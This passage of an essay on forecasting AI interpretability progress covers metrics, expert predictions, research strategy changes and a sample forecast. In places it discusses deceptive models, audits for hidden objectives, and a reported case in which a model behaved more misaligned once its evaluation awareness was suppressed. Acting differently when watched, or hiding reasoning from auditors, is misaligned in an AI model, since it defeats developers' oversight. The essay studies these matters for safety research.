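These studies use such different measures that it is hard to say which methods are improving. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues propose judging all methods along five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the method's importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between the scores and the measured effects |
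| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Share of inputs on which the chosen components have a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the result survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement between runs with different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Performance lost when researchers disable them |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Improvement in people's predictions of the model's behaviour |

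Causal validity has three parts, necessity, sufficiency and specificity, because passing one test is weak evidence of passing the others. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right. If disabling a circuit reduces this to 30%, the necessity score is $1 - 30/90$, or 0.67. If the circuit alone gets 60% right, its sufficiency score is $60/90$, also 0.67. Specificity is the circuit's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and on a set of control behaviours. A circuit with an effect of 60 points on the target and 30 on each of two controls scores 0.5.

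These ratios can mislead when guessing gives a good score. On yes-or-no questions, a useless circuit would answer correctly about half the time, so its sufficiency score would be $50/90$, or 0.56. The survey recommends comparing each circuit with random sets of components of the same size, which would reveal this problem.

The framework includes percent recovered as a measure of completeness but doesn't solve the problem with it. Barez and colleagues suggest limiting the measure to values between 0 and 1, which would prevent impossible percentages but still make a large loss of training compute look small.

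The most direct measure of understanding in the framework is explanation utility:

$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

An explanation's utility is how much it improves people's predictions of what a model will do on new inputs. If 70% of their predictions are right with the explanation and 55% without it, its utility is 15 percentage points. This measure is close to the definition of a transparent system, and explanations that sound convincing but don't help people predict the model don't raise the score. Measuring utility is expensive, and the result depends on the participants' expertise and on which inputs they see.

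Barez and colleagues want researchers to choose the behaviour and the baselines first, vary the random seeds and settings, and report all five dimensions, including failures. They acknowledge that the thresholds for success are somewhat arbitrary and that a full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies. Even a partial evaluation would make it harder to publish only the examples that worked.

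### Which measures have a usable history

A forecaster needs several results from the same test over several years. Few interpretability measures provide this, mainly because researchers have changed the model, method and scoring at the same time.

Added loss has the best record over time, because researchers have reported it for SAEs since 2023 and can recalculate it for old methods on public models such as GPT-2 small. The published percentages aren't directly comparable, since replacing activations with zeros gives a different baseline from replacing them with their average. In the earlier example, if using the average gave a loss of 7 instead of 13, the same explanation's score would fall from 91% to 80%. When studies publish the raw losses, readers can convert them to the same scale.

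Description scores also go back to 2023, but they don't show a trend because OpenAI's 1.7%, Anthropic's median of 0 out of 14 for neurons and Goodfire's 95% come from different models and tests. Researchers could produce comparable scores by using new tools to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL and scoring the descriptions with OpenAI's 2023 method.

Public benchmarks with fixed tasks are the best prospects for measuring progress in practical usefulness. Barez and colleagues list four: MIB tests circuits and causal variables, AxBench tests steering, RAVEL tests whether a method can locate particular concepts, and SAEBench tests SAEs. All four date from 2024 or 2025, so they have short track records. Auditing games and model assessments are closer to what developers need, but so far each has used a different model or a different problem. Explanation utility best fits the question of how far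 people understand large models, but it has no comparable record for them.

Even with a consistent measure, the choice between a share and a total can reverse the apparent trend. inneratom-ai found that larger models in the same family need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. As models grow, they would therefore appear to become easier to study in a forecast of the share but harder in a forecast of the number.

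Forecasters also have to decide whether to keep measuring progress on the same model. Rising scores on GPT-2 would show that methods are improving, but researchers could still be falling behind on the newest models. Tracking both an old model and the best current one would show whether interpretability is catching up.

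## Forecasts of interpretability progress

Few published predictions about interpretability give both a date and a checkable result. The best known is in Amodei's April 2025 essay, which says Anthropic's goal is to get to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

### The goal for 2027

In a separate, more ambitious forecast, Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035) interpretability will become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, an "MRI for AI". He gave no probability for the goal or the bet. In the same essay he wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, so by his own dates the systems that most need inspecting could arrive years before the tools to inspect them reliably.

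If "by 2027" means before the year begins, Anthropic has less than four weeks left, and its published results do not show that it has reached the goal. If it means by the end of 2027, the question is still open. Anthropic's tools have found some real problems, such as the faulty training examples that made a model answer in Russian. But showing that they detect "most" problems would require knowing the total, and nobody does. Suppose a developer learns of 40 problems in a year and its internal tools detected 30 of them. That is 75% of the known problems, but if another 60 went unnoticed, the tools detected only 30% of the total.

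Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* in reply to the essay. He had once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He now expected neither interpretability nor behavioural tests to provide such safeguards for superintelligence without substantial breakthroughs. Both he and Amodei could be right, because Amodei's goal for 2027 is much easier to meet. A tool that caught 80% of problems would arguably meet it, but would fail 200 times as often as Nanda's standard allows.

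### Casper's scored predictions

In May 2024, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher and frequent critic of interpretability research, gave probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might do. That paper was *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

| What the paper might do | Casper's probability | Did it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show features that look sensible to a reader | 99% | Yes |
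| Change the model's behaviour in hand-picked cases | 95% | Yes |
| Demonstrate a useful type of task on a hand-picked example | 80% | Yes |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data covered | 25% | No |
| Fine-tune a model through its SAE better than standard methods do | 20% | No |
| Restrict a model to the abilities its job needs | 20% | No |
| Detect unusual inputs without training for it | 15% | No |
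| Make a model more robust by disturbing its SAE features during training | 10% | No |
| Find and fix a new flaw that the SAE's training data did not cover | 5% | No |
| Make any edit a researcher might ask for | 5% | No |

Casper gave the paper $1-p$ points for each thing it did and subtracted $p$ for each thing it did not do:

$$(0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20) - (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = -0.74$$

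Casper's score for the paper was −0.74, which is the number of successes, 3, minus the number he expected, 3.74. He concluded that the paper had underperformed. The score measures how the paper did against his expectations, not how accurate his forecasts were, since someone who gave all ten items a 30% chance would have scored exactly zero. The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and the outcomes, where zero is perfect. Casper's was 0.02, compared with 0.21 for someone who answered 30% every time. He predicted the paper's results well, although a few of the items were easy.

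His expectations rested on a scale of five tiers of rigour:

1. **Pontification:** researchers assert an interpretation without testing it.
2. **Basic science:** they use the interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and it comes true.
3. **Toy demonstrations:** they do a useful type of task, but in a simplified or hand-picked case.
4. **Useful engineering:** their tool competes with the best other methods on a useful task.
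5. **Net safety benefit:** the tool reduces risk by more than it helps developers build dangerous capabilities.

The 2024 paper did not go beyond the third tier. Casper thought researchers had barely reached the fourth, mainly through a 2023 study in which Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to expert players. More work now belongs in the fourth tier. AI agents with verbal readouts beat the baselines at auditing a misaligned model, and steering with single neurons works about as well as trained methods. It is harder to show that work has reached the fifth tier, because that requires estimating how much the same tools speed up AI development.

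Later in 2024 Casper made eight predictions about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, this time requiring SAEs to compete with good alternatives. He gave 60% to fixing a harmful behaviour that the training data covered and between 10% and 20% to each of the others, for a total of 1.65 expected successes. Rohin Shah of DeepMind objected that "next SAE paper" was a fragile criterion, because a team with one good result would publish it alone, or the paper might report negative results. He recommended using dates instead. In 2025 DeepMind's team did publish negative results, which none of the eight predictions described.

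Nanda had also opened a prediction market on whether SAEs, or a similar technique, would beat baselines on a practical task within a year. It stood at 63% when Casper wrote, and he thought the true chance was higher. Much of the following year's evidence was unfavorable to SAEs. Linear probes beat them in DeepMind's test on harmful prompts and, on average, in the broader comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues. The best evidence for SAEs came from the hidden-objective game, but a team without SAEs also won it. A single question is weak evidence about the market's accuracy, because events with a 63% chance should fail to happen more than a third of the time.

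### Useful interpretability in 2035

*AI 2040*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), gives a much later date, 2035, for mechanistic interpretability to start greatly outperforming common-sense observation of AI behaviour. They call the scenario, published by the AI Futures Project, a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and humanity makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. In 2035, researchers can often tell whether an AI is lying, and can sometimes trace the reasons for a decision.

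The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn thinks 2035 is far too late, even within the scenario, in which only half of citizens have jobs by 2033 and the median American receives $200,000 a year from AI labour. 1a3orn expects AI to enormously speed up interpretability research well before it replaces half of human work. The field is also very young, and 1a3orn estimates that growing human interest alone would bring 1.5 to 6 times as much progress in the next three years as in the field's entire history. With AI assistance, the estimate rises to between 4 and 80 times.

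A reply to 1a3orn was somewhat less optimistic. It rated reading model internals as a bit useful in mid-2026 and, under the scenario's conditions, modestly useful in 2029 and very useful in 2035. It conceded that the scenario's wording probably understates how useful the tools would be by then.

The argument that AI systems should be able to automate interpretability research earlier than most jobs is persuasive, because the experiments run entirely on computers and many give results within hours. The estimates of progress are weaker because they assume that more research brings a similar increase in understanding. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda writes that he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024, when his team was trying to make sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct activations better. He might not have learned much more if his team had done eighty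 times as much work on reconstruction, because it was the wrong measure.

### Changes of strategy as evidence

In July 2025, Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he no longer saw a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Wiblin summarized this by saying that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda had once hoped for a low chance of an enormous benefit from interpretability, but now expected a high chance of a medium-sized one. He thought a tool that picked up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still be helpful if developers combined it with other safeguards.

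His team announced the change that December. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists reasons why near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach. SAEs leave errors that show no sign of going away. When researchers disable one component of a model, other parts compensate, which makes experiments harder to interpret. Models now also work through long chains of text and use external tools, so researchers have to explain much more than a single prediction.

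The team's main example of a better approach was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing evaluation awareness raised the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in tests from 0% to about 8%. Anthropic's researchers found the direction to suppress by taking the difference between the model's activations on just two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. Despite years of work on SAEs, they did no better than this simple method.

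This change of strategy is good evidence of what experienced researchers expect, especially since they had put a lot of work into the approach they were leaving. It is weaker evidence that full understanding is impossible. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and particularly values results within two to five, so it would rationally drop even a project certain to succeed in fifteen. It also says it can't rule out that the more ambitious approach will succeed.

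Some researchers thought this way of choosing projects was a mistake. One comment on the DeepMind post argued that people can rarely plan the most important breakthroughs, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, called the outcome entirely foreseeable. A later critique, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, warns that if researchers judge every tool by its score against simple baselines, the work that survives will be whatever beat them, whether or not it produced any understanding.

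Anthropic changed its priorities a year later for different reasons, which Lindsey says were mainly present safety needs. The team now looks at most 18 months ahead for much of its work, so many of the benefits should be visible by the middle of 2028. Detecting problems is also now more central to the team's work, so the change probably makes Amodei's goal for 2027 a little more likely to be met and complete reverse-engineering by the early 2030s less likely.

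The Anthropic and DeepMind teams read each other's work, and DeepMind's team used an Anthropic result to justify its own change, so their views are not independent evidence for a forecast.

### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, replied to DeepMind's team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares pragmatic methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. Such a fix may stop working at any time, and nobody will know why. Someone who understands the mechanism is more likely to know which changes would break the fix. This matters because future AI systems will probably differ a lot from today's.

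Gao also disputes that progress towards full understanding is hard to measure. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from their explanations and measure how much performance drops. Every existing technique scores zero on their strictest tests, so they use weaker tests and can work towards the stricter ones.

Gao cites shrinking circuits as evidence of progress. The 2022 circuit for completing the sentence about Mary and John had 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. OpenAI's weight-sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because his team trained new models to be readable, while the earlier researchers explained an existing one. A trend line through the two results would therefore reflect both better explanations and networks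 that are easier to explain.

Gao sees the next big milestone as an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, from which researchers could learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He gives no date and acknowledges that full understanding "might not even be possible". One reply argued that it is unattainable because a model absorbs more detail from the world than any person could hold, and because answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might invalidate the answer. A more sympathetic reply said that a research programme should count as promising if it could produce useful results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour. By that standard, DeepMind's team and Gao could agree on most of the facts and still make different research choices.

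### Writing a question that somebody can settle

A forecast should specify a result that people with opposite expectations would judge the same way. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of the company's former safety goals, contains a useful example, although it concerns jailbreaks rather than interpretability. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of becoming as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It set a target date of 1 January 2027, described the comparison that would determine whether it had met the goal, and stated "moderate confidence". It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. The example is weaker as a model because Anthropic judged its own success and did not state its confidence as a number.

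Amodei's goal could become a question of the same kind:

*By 31 December 2030, will auditors who can read a leading model's internals find at least 80% of the problems that an independent team has hidden in 50 versions of it, with false alarms on at most 10% of 50 unaltered versions, and find at least 20 percentage points more than equally funded auditors without that access?*

With the unaltered versions included, a tool cannot pass by flagging every model. The comparison with other auditors prevents interpretability from getting credit for what anyone could learn by talking to the model. "Leading" would also need a definition, such as a top-five place in a named index within the past year.

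Testing fifty versions gives only a rough answer. A set of tools that finds 75% of such problems in the long run would still, by luck, find at least 80% in about one test out of four. Problems hidden on purpose may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident, so a "yes" would not prove that Anthropic could detect most real ones.

### Milestones in order

Evan Hubinger's 2022 technology tree breaks a distant goal into eight levels, which combine several distinctions. One is whether a tool works only in favourable cases or also in the worst case. Another is whether it examines a finished model, follows the model through training, or meets the most demanding requirement, staying reliable even when developers use its readings to train the model. A third is whether it works only on an honest model or also on one that is trying to deceive its developers.

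Researchers have had many successes in favourable cases, including the Dallas prompt and the addition network. They can also follow some features through training. But they have no general tool for the worst case, even for honest models. Testing a tool on random prompts can't establish that it works in the worst case, because nobody may have tried that case.

If success at step B requires success at step A, B can't be more likely than A. For example, it is inconsistent to give a 40% chance to finding most planted problems by 2030 and a 50% chance to finding most problems in models that actively hide them. But research doesn't always follow the order of the steps. Verbal readouts gave useful information about large models before anyone had fully explained a 432-parameter network.

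### Trends and earlier breakthroughs

Lost training compute is the best candidate for a measure to track over time. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Repeating that measurement each year on the same public model would produce a usable trend, at least for how accurately the tools reproduce what the model does.

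Trends in effort are easier to find, but they can't continue unchanged. According to Wiblin, the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Growth from 10 people to 300, for example, would mean the field roughly doubled every year, and five more years at that rate would require almost 10,000 people. Far fewer people work on the approach DeepMind's team favours: 30 to 60 full-time researchers, according to *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025). Much faster growth in effort would have to come from AI agents.

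New interpretability tools have arrived fairly often. Potts lists several that improved AI systems, starting with a new attribution method that Zeiler and Fergus used in 2013 to find a better image classifier. But new methods tend to achieve less than first reported. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda gives the example of a paper in which David Bau's group edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, as if its knowledge had changed. Later work suggested that the edit had overridden the old fact without removing it. If someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome".

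Researchers also change their minds about what the main obstacle is. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described superposition as the challenge his team was trying to resolve and scalability as one that would remain. By late 2026, Cammarata and others doubted that superposition was ever the main reason neurons seemed hard to read. A 2023 question about whether researchers would "solve superposition by 2026" would therefore have no clear answer today. Casper's second list had the same weakness, since he asked about SAEs just before DeepMind's team lost interest in them. A question about whether researchers could find 80% of planted problems would still make sense, whichever tools they used.

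### Conditions that could change the forecast

Interpretability progress depends most on how much research AI systems will do. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, November 2026) reports two estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put it at about 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo at over 50%. AI could take over most interpretability research without being that capable, so the chance that it does so before 2029 should be higher.

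Forecasters may soon be able to track this condition directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI research and development is done by AI, and includes a first set from inside the company. A separate figure for interpretability would be more useful here, since a lab might automate capabilities work first.

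Another condition is whether models keep writing their reasoning down. In 2025 Nanda called it extraordinarily convenient that models "just think in English", but warned that this was very fragile. Lindsey's evidence that newer models can do more without writing it out suggests the warning was justified. Silent reasoning makes auditors who rely on text less successful, which helps the internal tools achieve the 20-point lead in the question above. But it also gives those tools more to explain, so they are less likely to find 80% of the problems.

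The time available could change too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still lists how well developers can look inside a model among the factors that determine whether they lose control of it. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei had argued in 2025 that even a one- or two-year lead over China could decide whether an "MRI for AI" is ready in time, because democracies could use part of that lead to work on interpretability. A pause in releases helps less if labs keep improving models internally.

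### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are illustrative, except where the text attributes an estimate to a named researcher.

Let $a$ be the chance that AI surpasses every human expert before 2029. Erdil's estimate is 20% and Kokotajlo's is "over 50%". Counting Kokotajlo's as 60% gives a midpoint of 40%. Let $b$, say 70%, be the chance that somebody pays for and runs the test in the question by the end of 2030.

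The internal tools then have to pass two milestones. They must meet the standard on a model that their developers have studied for a long time, and then on a new one. If AI has surpassed the experts, suppose the chance is 70% for the first milestone and 70% for the next once they have passed the first. Multiplying gives $c_1$, about 50%. If it has not, suppose the chances are 30% and 50%, which gives $c_0$, or 15%. The probability of a "yes" is

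$$P = b\,\big[a\,c_1 + (1-a)\,c_0\big] = 0.7 \times (0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.15) \approx 0.20$$

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Range | Resulting forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI surpasses every expert before 2029 ($a$) | 40% | 20–60% | 15–25% |
| Somebody runs the test ($b$) | 70% | 50–90% | 15–26% |
| Tools succeed with such AI ($c_1$) | 50% | 20–80% | 12–29% |
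| Tools succeed without it ($c_0$) | 15% | 5–30% | 16–27% |

The forecast is most sensitive to $c_1$, the probability that the tools succeed once extremely capable AI can work on them. Varying $c_1$ across its range changes the forecast more than switching between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's views on whether such AI will arrive in time. This ranking depends on the range given to each input, and $c_1$ has the widest because there is so little evidence about it. Nanda calls thousands of years' worth of work by AI researchers "a crazy anomaly" that he can't reason well about. 1a3orn's argument implies a high value for $c_1$. But the models being inspected would also be more capable and might do more of their reasoning without writing it out, which could keep $c_1$ low.

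Researchers could narrow that range before 2029 by giving today's agents 1, 10 and 100 times a baseline computing time to audit the same set of altered models, and recording the share of hidden problems they find. If the share rose from 30% to 50% and then 70%, a high value of $c_1$ would be reasonable. If it stayed near 30%, more AI labour alone would be unlikely to help much, and the forecast should move towards 12%.
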